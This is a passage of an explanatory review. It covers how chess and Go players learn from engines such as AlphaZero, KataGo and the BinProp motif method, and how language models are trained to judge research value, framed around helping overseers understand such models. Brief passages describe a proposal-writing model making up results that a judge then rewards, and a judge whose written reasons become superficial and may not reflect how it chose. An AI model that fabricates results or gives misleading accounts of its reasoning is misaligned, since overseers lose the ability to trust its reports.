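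*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt. According to the blogger, strong players often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject the right move because they miss something in their calculations. The blogger's example is the bishop puzzle, where the positions with Black's pawn on h6 and on h7 look almost the same, but only accurate calculation shows why one is good for White and the other is not.

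This is a good reason not to treat every mistake in Phase 1 as a missing concept. It doesn't explain why the scores rose, since an hour with AlphaZero's lines is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate much better. But it does make the higher scores weaker evidence that the players learned concepts new to humans. Their scores would also rise if they already had a concept and studying the lines only led them to trust it. Three of the four players had solved some puzzles before any teaching, so they could find at least some of AlphaZero's moves with what they already knew.

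The scores could also understate what the players learned. The researchers noticed that in Phase 3 the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one, which counted as a mistake. They call this overthinking and suggest that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. To show that overthinking hid real learning, they would need to compare how often the players mentioned AlphaZero's move in Phases 1 and 3, but they don't report this comparison.

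Phase 3 was also the only test after the teaching. The group did not check whether the players still recognised the concepts weeks later, or measure any effect on their results in games. Learning three or four concepts would be unlikely to change a player's Elo rating detectably, so it is understandable that the group didn't measure this. But the study leaves open whether agreeing with AlphaZero more often makes a grandmaster play better.

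### When AlphaZero's move is the wrong one for a person

The players did not always accept that AlphaZero's move was the best. In one puzzle, AlphaZero, playing Black, forces a draw by advancing a pawn to g4, which gives up any hope of winning. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves also draw but give White chances to go wrong, at no risk to Black.

Schut and colleagues see this as an example of how AlphaZero's aims differ from people's. AlphaZero assumes an opponent as strong as itself, so it treats two moves that should both lead to a draw as equally good. But the marking scheme counts only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a player could gain a point here by choosing a move that is worse against a human opponent.

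In another puzzle, the players had even less to learn from AlphaZero's choice because the position was a draw with several reasonable continuations. AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, while the grandmaster preferred other moves. The researchers present this puzzle as a shortcoming of their method for finding prototypes, which included it because they had not required one move to be clearly best.

They offer three further reasons why AlphaZero and people choose different moves. One is that people learn rules about what matters in a position, such as controlling the centre, bringing out their pieces and getting the king to safety, and these rules influence which moves they consider. AlphaZero seems more willing to give up material or switch from one side of the board to the other. In the position where it regroups its queen to c1, for instance, the grandmaster in the study captured on h5.

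A human player with an advantage often tries to simplify the position and win quickly to save time and energy. AlphaZero's training doesn't penalize slow wins, which may be why it often prefers quiet moves that keep an advantage for longer.

The last difference is computing power. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to a1, away from its king, which Black is preparing to attack. The grandmaster said the attack would worry them, but AlphaZero had found a tactical defence several moves ahead. The move is safe only for a player who can find that defence. Schut and colleagues admit that this ability can't be transferred, but argue that AlphaZero may use it to find ideas that people can still learn.

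They offer these explanations as conjectures based on examples, and the examples don't separate the causes cleanly. The quiet pawn move in place of the bishop sacrifice could reflect AlphaZero's preference for slower plans, better calculation or lower valuation of attacks. The cause matters for teaching. If a grandmaster overlooks a good plan because of a rule learned as a child, examples from AlphaZero could help. If the plan works only with calculation that no person can do at the board, imitating it could make the player worse.

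### Repeating the study

Schut and colleagues published all the puzzle prototypes they used with the players. Outside researchers could use another engine to check how many of the positions have a single best move, or give the same puzzles to new players with a proper comparison group. They can't regrade the original answers, because Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual solutions for privacy reasons.

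Researchers could also make new puzzles without access to AlphaZero by starting from the public code for *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, which looks for dynamic concepts in Leela Chess Zero. Someone would still need to test these puzzles on people.

A new study could also test harder kinds of transfer. Lomasov and colleagues point out that Schut's group analysed only standard chess positions. A player who had learned a general way of restricting the opponent should also be able to use it in Chess960.

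Schut and colleagues gave the players a fixed hour with a few printed lines, and suggest that more time could lead to deeper insights. They also propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. The grandmaster who rejected the pawn advance because of the rook move to c5 could then have played that move for Black and found out what was wrong with it.

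## Learning from engines without opening the network

The grandmasters in Schut's study saw positions chosen with concept vectors, along with AlphaZero's lines of play, but never the network's activations. Players can also study an engine's games and evaluations without researchers' help. How much do they learn from this, and what does reading the network add?

### Patterns in AlphaZero's games

DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's chess games in December 2017 and 200 more a year later (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*). In January 2019, the chess masters Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed many more in their book *Game Changer*. One pattern they highlighted is the "march of the rook's pawn". When the opposing king has castled on the kingside, AlphaZero often pushes the pawn at that edge of the board as far as h6, where it restricts the king's movement.

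A player can use this pattern in the next game, because it covers when to consider the pawn move and what the move is for. Sadler and Regan found it by going through games. Krishnan and Martens (2022) noted in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* that people's discoveries from game-playing programs had so far come from this kind of analysis, done by hand or with an engine's help.

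Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, said in June 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". An effect on the quality of elite play is harder to find. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million moves that elite players made between 1985 and 2021 with the recommendations of strong engines. The moves mostly improved at a steady rate, and neural-network engines had no significant effect on the best players. (In the article's introduction, they claim a marked improvement in the late 2010s, which contradicts this result.) But players this strong have little room to improve, and the data end only three years after Leela Chess Zero brought AlphaZero's methods to the public. A player's style can also change without improving the average move.

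### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The evidence is clearer in Go. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measured how much each move by a professional cost compared with the engine's choice:

$$\Delta = V(\text{position after the engine's move}) - V(\text{position after the player's move})$$

$V$ is the player's chance of winning, as estimated by the open-source program Leela Zero. If the engine's move gives a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The researchers calculated this gap for 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020 and found an average of 3.5 points.

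After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study the moves it had played but couldn't use it to analyse other positions. Leela Zero, released in October 2017, let them enter any position and see the likely continuations and each side's chances. The gap hardly changed between the match and Leela Zero's release, then fell clearly. The improvement came in the first 50 moves of the game, with no visible change between moves 51 and 140. Professionals who couldn't use the programs because they were doing military service didn't improve, which makes it less likely that some other change in professional Go explains the result, though soldiers presumably also had less time to practise.

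Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. These "reasoning processes" are continuations and evaluations that any user can see, so the professionals didn't need to know what Leela Zero's activations represented. The comparison also can't show which part of the new tools helped, because players got explanations, practice on any position they liked and far more examples at the same time.

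In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2022), Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern. As Bilalić and colleagues summarise it, move quality was fairly stable until a free engine appeared in 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The largest study covers 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) evaluated the moves with KataGo, another superhuman program, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

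They also looked at when each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the first ten had not, the tenth was the novel move. Over the decades, the novel move tended to come later, because the record of past games kept growing. After the superhuman programs appeared, it suddenly came earlier.

The novel moves also got better. Before the programs, they were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 points worse. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. This fits the idea that professionals learned to find good moves of their own, but they might also have been copying the programs' moves, which were new only in the record of human games.

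### Memorised moves and understanding

A cheating case shows why the measure can't distinguish these explanations. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online match and later confessed. In the 2020 study, Shin and colleagues found that her average gap over the first 50 moves of that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other matches. They present this as evidence that the measure works, since it detected the engine's help. But the measure also makes someone who copies an engine without understanding its moves look like a better decision-maker.

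In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues ran several tests for memorisation. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers excluded these, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice also improved, even though a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any game in the historical record. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, dating them just before the superhuman programs appeared. If players had been repeating the engines' new openings, many of their novel moves should no longer have counted as novel, but the trend in novelty barely changed.

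These tests make it unlikely that players were reciting whole openings, but Go players also memorise joseki, which are standard sequences for one corner of the board. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says that players now study the joseki that AlphaGo Zero invented and that these have become the norm in top-level play. A position can be new as a whole and still contain a familiar corner, so on move 25 of an unprecedented game, a professional may play a move from a memorised engine sequence. That move might not be KataGo's first choice for that board, yet still be better than the one from the older human sequence. In these tests, the move would count as evidence against memorisation.

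*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) suggests that copying may be a large part of what happened. It reports that human moves have matched an AlphaGo Zero-style program's much more often since 2017, and raises the possibility that people copy the program's solutions and keep using them. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

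It may be too late for a cleaner comparison in Go between professionals who have learned from superhuman programs and those who have not. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) describes these programs as ubiquitous in serious study, so few professionals remain in the second group.

### How BinProp finds patterns

Sadler and Regan had to notice patterns in AlphaZero's games themselves. Press and Golubev's preprint *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (October 2026) automates this step with a method called BinProp, short for "binary properties". BinProp uses an engine's moves and evaluations but not its activations. It looks for motifs, which are yes/no properties of a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". Each motif is a short Python program that anyone can run on any board.

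The researchers started with 200,000 positions from online games between strong players. According to Stockfish, the player to move was ahead by between 1.25 and 2.5 pawns in half of them and behind by that much in the other half. Over 100 rounds, a language model proposes one motif at a time. The system runs each program on the positions and calculates how much more often the motif holds when the player is winning:

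$$\Delta(f) = \Pr(f \text{ is true} \mid \text{winning}) - \Pr(f \text{ is true} \mid \text{losing})$$

Winning positions have a material advantage 61.5% of the time and losing positions 5.5% of the time, a difference ($\Delta$) of 56 percentage points. The system keeps a motif only if its $\Delta$ is greater than one percentage point. This $\Delta$ is unrelated to the gap in the Go studies.

The system also rejects a new motif if over 70% of the winning positions where it holds also satisfy an existing motif, unless the new one has a higher $\Delta$, in which case it replaces the old one. For example, one proposed motif, about having extra pieces other than pawns, held in 10,870 winning positions. The system rejected it because the player was also ahead in material in every one of them. The language model receives the results, including examples of its mistakes, before it proposes the next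 motif.

To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp compares positions that could arise after each. A motif's fit is the lower of two percentages: how often it is true after the better move and how often it is false after the worse one. BinProp ranks motifs by $\Delta$ multiplied by fit. For example, a motif with a $\Delta$ of 12 points that is true in three of four positions after the better move, and in none after the worse one, scores 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.09. A language model then turns the highest-ranked motifs into sentences.

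The comparison resembles the one Schut's group made between chosen and inferior rollouts, but instead of a direction in the network's activations, BinProp looks for a program that can separate the positions using only the board.

### Nearby negatives and the pawn on d6

A property that separates a few boards is easy to find. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positions after the pawn capture and false in those after the queen capture, but it explains little about why one side is better.

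The researchers detect such motifs with "nearby negatives". To make one, they follow a good continuation but replace one of the favoured player's later moves with a weaker one that loses the advantage. The resulting position looks much like the good ones, so a motif based on an incidental detail will probably still hold there. For example, Black still has a pawn on d6 in the nearby negative, although the advantage is gone.

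Their generalisation score uses 100 starting positions from master games. For each one, the researchers show the language model four positions that follow the better move and four that follow the worse move, then test its motifs on eight new positions of each kind and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on these three groups. The pawn motif would score zero if it were right about all 16 ordinary positions but wrong about all eight nearby negatives.

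### What the scores show

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with direct prompting, in which the model proposes motifs for each position without first building a tested collection. BinProp raised the average score of Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 from 3.1% to 29.6%. It raised the average for all eight models tested, although the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain just includes zero.

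BinProp's best score, 29.6%, shows that its motifs fail less completely on similar boards than those from direct prompting, but it doesn't measure the share of Stockfish's preferences that BinProp explains. If a program tossed a fair coin for each board, the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 35%, which is higher than BinProp's score. This is because a coin toss gets about half of each group of similar boards right, while a motif that stays true across a group can easily score zero.

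Other evidence suggests that the score measures something useful. The researchers built simple evaluation formulas from sets of ten motifs and checked how often each formula chose the same continuation as Stockfish. Formulas from sets with higher generalisation scores tended to match Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

It is less clear which parts of BinProp produce the improvement. In shorter runs with a similar amount of computation, three of the four best models did better when they proposed motifs without seeing earlier results. Checking that a motif fits the example positions mattered much more. When the researchers skipped this check and selected motifs by $\Delta$ alone, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%.

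Press and Golubev also tested a method that uses a network's internals. The method, from Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper *Concept-guided chess commentary generation and evaluation*, ranks 21 concept probes for Leela Chess Zero and gives the top five concepts to a language model, which writes a commentary. It scored 5.1% with Fable 5. For one knight move in a game from 1980, the language model wrote that the knight was in the centre, while BinProp's motif combined material, king safety and attacking pressure.

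This comparison is weak evidence against using internals. Fable 5 had to translate each commentary into yes/no programs, whereas BinProp produces such programs from the start. A commentary scored zero if none of its programs worked and passed checks for meaning. The probes also covered only concepts that people had already defined, so the comparison doesn't test the unlabelled vectors that Schut's group extracted.

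### Whether players prefer the explanations

Fifteen titled players, none of them grandmasters, together made 232 blind comparisons between an explanation from BinProp and one from direct prompting. Each time, they chose the one that better explained why a position was good for one side. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Questions included | Choices | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation |
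|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

Players seem to prefer BinProp, but all three intervals for that preference include 50%, so they may have no preference. The evidence that they prefer higher-scoring explanations is slightly stronger. Even a clear preference would not show that anyone had learned from the explanations, because the players, unlike the grandmasters in Schut's study, did not solve new positions afterwards.

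### Go and move 37

BinProp also improved the scores of all eight models in Go, with KataGo supplying the evaluations. Fable 5's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. Direct prompting often produced motifs tied to particular points on the board, such as three black stones on a fixed segment. BinProp found more general ones, such as a motif that compares how many stones each side has in groups close to capture. But the method doesn't always help: in draughts, Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

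The researchers also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared the move with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, played each continuation forward for eight moves, and found three motifs that held only after move 37. People wanted this kind of explanation after the match, but the example is only an illustration. Because the researchers had a collection of motifs to choose from, a few might distinguish almost any move from three others by chance. The motifs also came from positions that KataGo had evaluated, and AlphaGo may have preferred the move for other reasons.

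BinProp explains positions, and Press and Golubev do not claim that it reproduces the engine's reasoning. They say their score measures how well motifs distinguish favourable positions from unfavourable ones.

### Plans in words

A player who knows that a good position has pressure on the enemy king may still not know what to play. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, therefore turned engine analysis into plans. For each puzzle, they took Stockfish's best moves for the player and its three strongest replies for the opponent at each turn. A language model described the resulting tree of moves, and a second player tried to solve the puzzle using the description.

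They judged a plan by converting the position the player reached into a chance of winning. Because a plan may work only if the opponent plays the expected moves, they tried three opponent replies at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst. The table shows average results for two OpenAI language models acting as the player, with plans written by o3.

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
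|---|---|---|
| Only the position | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Concept names, such as "fork" | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| A plan in words | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| The engine's tree as data | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Engine plays the moves itself | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Concept names helped the weaker model somewhat but didn't help o3. This suggests that naming the right idea is often not enough to make a player choose the right moves. Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on puzzles from a children's chess book. The students averaged 0.44 without help, 0.51 with a plan from o3, and 0.53 with the book's explanation. When o3 solved the same puzzles, its own plans helped it more than the book's explanations did. Language models are therefore a risky substitute for people when testing explanations.

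The students could see each plan while they solved the puzzle it described, so their scores show that they could follow the plan, but not that they learned anything for the next puzzle. Press and Golubev tested an adapted version of the method with their own metric, and it scored only 2.4%. That result is weak evidence about the method's quality, because a plan describes what to do, while the metric rewards yes/no properties of the board.

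Krishnan and Martens found that readable rules can produce bad moves. They rewrote seven familiar tactics, such as forks and pins, as logical rules that suggest moves, and tested them on 325,830 positions. By Stockfish's evaluation, all seven rules produced worse moves than random choice did. A rule that finds every possible fork is easy to understand, but it will also suggest forks that lose a piece.

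### What reading the activations adds

The behavioural methods don't require access to a network's internals. Professionals improved with programs whose activations they never examined, and BinProp needs only an engine that can evaluate positions. This would also be an advantage with a research-value model whose developer kept its parameters private. Anyone can also run a BinProp motif on a new board and see where it fails, which outsiders can't do with AlphaZero's concept vectors.

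Reading the activations is more useful for finding out why a network chose a move. BinProp could not distinguish two engines that gave every position the same evaluation and chose the same moves, even if they reached their evaluations differently. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the middle layers find the sacrifice, but the network's final choice of a quiet move gives no sign of it.

Activations may also contain ideas that nobody would think to write down. BinProp can find a motif only if a language model proposes it, and these models learned chess largely from human writing. Most of the motif collections they produced include material advantage and the bishop pair. Some motifs are odder, such as one that counts material only in a rectangle from c3 to f6, but an odd rule isn't necessarily a new insight. Schut and colleagues' method doesn't need anyone to propose an idea first, so it could in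 principle uncover more machine-only knowledge. But the grandmaster results don't show that concept vectors yield better lessons than ordinary engine analysis would.

An experiment could compare these approaches. One group of players would study positions chosen with concept vectors, another would study positions chosen with BinProp motifs, and a third would spend the same time analysing games with an engine. All three would then solve the same new puzzles, which would have to come from a separate source so that no group had practised on the test material. If the concept-vector group improved most, that would be good evidence that reading the network helps people learn.

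## Models that learn to judge research

Most models built so far to judge the value of research are language models with extra training on past research. They usually compare two ideas instead of scoring one, because ranking two ideas is easier than agreeing on a scale for scores.

### Pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge on pairs taken from 2.1 million preprints. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so they paired papers only within the same narrow subject category and from around the same time. If $c_{hi}$ and $c_{lo}$ are the citation counts of the more and less cited paper, they kept a pair for training when

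$$c_{hi} - c_{lo} \ge 8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c_{hi} - c_{lo}}{c_{hi}} \ge 0.3$$

A pair of papers with 20 and 12 citations passes because the difference is 8, or 40% of the larger count, while a pair with 100 and 80 fails because the difference is only 20%. This filter produced 720,341 pairs from papers published up to 2024, about 83% of them in physics.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The two papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and 50%, so the test leaves out pairs with similar citation counts.

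### Training Scientific Judge

The starting point is an existing language model, such as the open model Qwen3. For each pair, it writes eight separate answers, each consisting of some reasoning and a choice of paper A or B. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

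If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right, nothing distinguishes them, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

Tong and colleagues showed each test pair to the model twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always picking the paper shown first would score 0%. The table shows the results for the larger Qwen3 version, which has 30 billion parameters.

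| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained model's lead of about one point on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). The training brought a fairly small open model up to roughly the level of a leading one.

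### Remembering and predicting

The main test doesn't cleanly measure foresight, because the underlying language model may have been trained on text that shows which papers became famous. It would have no such information about an unpublished idea. In one pair from 2015, Scientific Judge correctly chose a paper on algorithms that combine quantum and ordinary computers, but its written reasoning included the statement that the algorithm "is cited in thousands of papers".

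The best evidence that memory doesn't fully explain the results comes from 194 pairs of papers published between September and December 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models. Training raised accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, almost the same gain as on the main test, so some of what the model learned applies to papers it can't have seen.

The model is less accurate in fields it wasn't trained on. When Tong and colleagues trained a separate version only on computer science, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the version trained on all fields. The high score on reviewers' ratings also came from an easy test, since the pairs were drawn from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

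The model may also be recognising well-known people or institutions. In a comparison involving Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, Scientific Judge's output listed "brand power" among the reasons to expect more citations. Tong and colleagues therefore tested pairs linked to the same computer scientist, and pairs on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so reputation and topic can't explain the whole gain.

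### Using the judge to train Scientific Thinker

A second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. During training it writes eight proposals for each paper. A 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compares every proposal with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and each proposal's reward is the share it wins:

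$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of proposals, and $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if proposal $o_i$ beats $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. A proposal that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then makes proposals with above-average rewards more likely, as it did with Scientific Judge's answers.

Tong and colleagues evaluated the proposals by asking three language models which of two would receive more citations and taking a majority vote. Across 200 starting papers, the majority chose the larger Scientific Thinker's proposal over its untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers used an untrained model as the judge during training, the figure was still 73.0%, so learning from citations accounts for only part of the improvement.

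Nobody carried out the proposals, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The vote also measured much the same thing as the training reward, so it mainly shows that Scientific Thinker learned to write proposals that language models predict will be cited. Some of those proposals read like abstracts of finished papers. One includes the claim that a new way of training language models recovers more correct answers than the usual method. A judge could prefer such a proposal because of results that Scientific Thinker made up.

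### Learning from experimental results

Citations reflect an idea's visibility as well as its merit. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more direct outcome, performance on benchmarks. Their system predicted which of two methods won on more benchmarks, using pairs that the same paper had compared on several. Language models wrote a description of each method without the results, so the system had to judge the idea alone.

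The system combines a version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 such pairs, with a program that finds and summarises relevant earlier papers. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The fine-tuned system got 77.0% right, compared with 51.4% for the same model without fine-tuning. As with Scientific Judge, the system had to choose correctly with the two methods shown in both orders.

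Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. They had a language model propose 289 features that might attract the system, such as being more mathematical. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% when the losing idea had it. For one feature, being tailored to a specific problem, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 62.0%. The system probably relies on some of these features, but not entirely on any one of them.

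In a 2026 successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. They trained a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters that scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. All their training pairs concerned language processing. On pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained model lost its advantage, scoring 45.7% to GPT-5's 46.0%. Both scores were still above the 25% that coin tosses would get.

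A model can choose between ideas without knowing how much difference either will make. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict the score after training for each of 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change 82% of the time, with an $r^2$ of 0.49.

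Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score really changed by 2 units (one unit being the typical spread of outcomes on a task), Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But a well-calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern, because it can't foresee everything that makes a change unusually large. If its predictions $p$ are right on average, a line fitted to them against the outcomes $y$ has the slope

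$$\frac{\text{Cov}(p, y)}{\text{Var}(y)} = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(y)} = r^2$$

For an $r^2$ of 0.49, the slope should be 0.49, but Opus 5.5's was 0.61. Fitting the line the other way round gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. For each extra unit of change Opus 5.5 predicted, the score changed by only about 0.8 more on average, so its predictions were somewhat too large.

### Which parts of AlphaZero have a counterpart

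Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker together look something like AlphaZero's two heads, because one evaluates and the other proposes. The table compares the parts.

| AlphaZero | Counterpart in research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A description of an idea, or of two ideas | The description may omit what decides the outcome |
| Value head | Scientific Judge, or a model that predicts experimental results | Usually compares two ideas instead of valuing one |
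| Policy head | Scientific Thinker | Writes open-ended text in place of choosing from 4,672 moves |
| Result of the game | Citations or benchmark scores | Arrives slowly and comes from people or experiments |
| Rules of the game | None | Nothing specifies exactly what follows from an idea |
| Tree search | None in Scientific Judge or Scientific Thinker | The models compare proposals but don't follow them up |
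| Self-play | None | The judge learns from a fixed archive of human research |

Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker correspond only loosely to AlphaZero's two heads. AlphaZero's heads share twenty blocks of the same network, so a concept represented there is available to both. Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker are separate networks, so a concept in one may not exist in the other.

Search is the biggest gap between Scientific Thinker and AlphaZero. AlphaZero can look ahead because the rules determine each new position. The tournament between Scientific Thinker's proposals only compares them as written, without working out what a research team would find in the first experiment or should try next. This matters for concept extraction because Schut's group took both the good and the bad examples for each concept from AlphaZero's search.

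Models that predict experimental results could fill part of this gap. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests language models as stand-ins for real experiments, using more than 2,600 records from nine research environments. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same environment improved the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. When the models helped choose experiments over several rounds, this knowledge increased the best gain by 15.8%. A program could in principle use such predictions to explore a tree of possible experiments, but errors would accumulate along each branch, whereas the rules of a game give AlphaZero the exact position after each move.

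There is also no equivalent of self-play. Scientific Judge improves Scientific Thinker, but Scientific Thinker doesn't improve Scientific Judge in return, because the new ideas aren't tested in experiments whose results could correct the judge.

### Written reasons and internal concepts

Unlike AlphaZero, which gives no reasons for its moves, Scientific Judge writes several paragraphs before each choice. In one comparison from 2025, it predicted that a new algorithm for training language models would receive more citations than a method for generating training data. The reasons it gave were that a major model already used the algorithm, and that training algorithms stay in use for years while methods for preparing data are soon replaced.

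An overseer could learn from the second argument. She could look for the same pattern in other papers, or object that some data methods have lasted. But the argument is text about one pair of papers, while a concept vector can score any input but comes without a verbal explanation. She also can't tell from the argument whether the network has a direction for "will stay in use" or reached its choice through something else, such as the popularity of the topic.

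The text may still affect the choice, because the model writes it first and then continues from it. But a model can choose well even when its reasons are poor. Mule and colleagues trained two versions of their model to write reasons before answering, and both scored 71.35%. One wrote coherent arguments, while the other's reasons shrank during training to superficial remarks, such as that an idea was "more recent", even where the descriptions contained no dates.

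A model can also judge research well without writing out its reasoning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on labels alone, and its accuracy fell from 77.0% to about 48% when they trained it on reasoning it had written itself. They call their system a black box. It gives an overseer only a verdict, and whatever it learned about promising ideas remains in its parameters.

### How the models compare with experts

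Tong and colleagues compared Scientific Judge only with other language models, so its 82.7% doesn't show whether it judges better than a researcher would. Wen and colleagues compared their system with 25 researchers in language processing, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times (48.9%) and the system was right 29 times (64.4%).

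Wen and colleagues describe this as a large margin, but treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 36 percentage points for the difference. The experts also did no better than guessing, so beating them would be a much weaker achievement than beating a chess grandmaster, who is very good at choosing moves.

Stronger evidence comes from a study of experiment design. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave language models and 24 human experts the same eight machine-learning problems. The model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI system wrote the code. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need less than half as much to reach the same score.

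This is good evidence of better-than-expert performance on these problems, but the problems were already defined and had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two other models fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models could also correct themselves after each experiment, which a research-value model can't do when it ranks proposals in advance. And nobody had to judge whether a problem was worth solving, which is what an overseer would most want help with.

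Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for components new to the literature and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people.

No comparable test exists for choosing what to work on, and the nearest attempt is small. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 47% to 80%, so it may have done no better than chance. A larger test would take a lot of work, because each unpublished idea took a researcher about 103 hours to carry out.

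## Applying the extraction procedure to a research-value model

Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could find concepts in systems other than AlphaZero, but they tested it only on chess. Applying it to a research-value model would require probing the model for criteria people already know, contrasting the proposals it prefers with those it rejects, and checking that any concepts this contrast finds affect the scores. The concepts would then be taught to a weaker model and shown to overseers through examples, to test whether the overseers can predict the research-value model's choices. Researchers have tried versions of these steps separately, mostly in chess or on models of everyday human preferences, but combining them for research proposals is conjecture.

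An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows what each step would involve. A funder can pay for one of two studies of why sleep improves memory. Proposal A, from a small lab, would test 40 volunteers. Two rival theories predict opposite results, so either result would count against one of them. Proposal B, from a famous institute, would test 4,000 people to confirm a link that earlier studies have found. The research-value model gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.6, and the overseer, who expected B to win, wants to know why.

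The model converts the two scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$$

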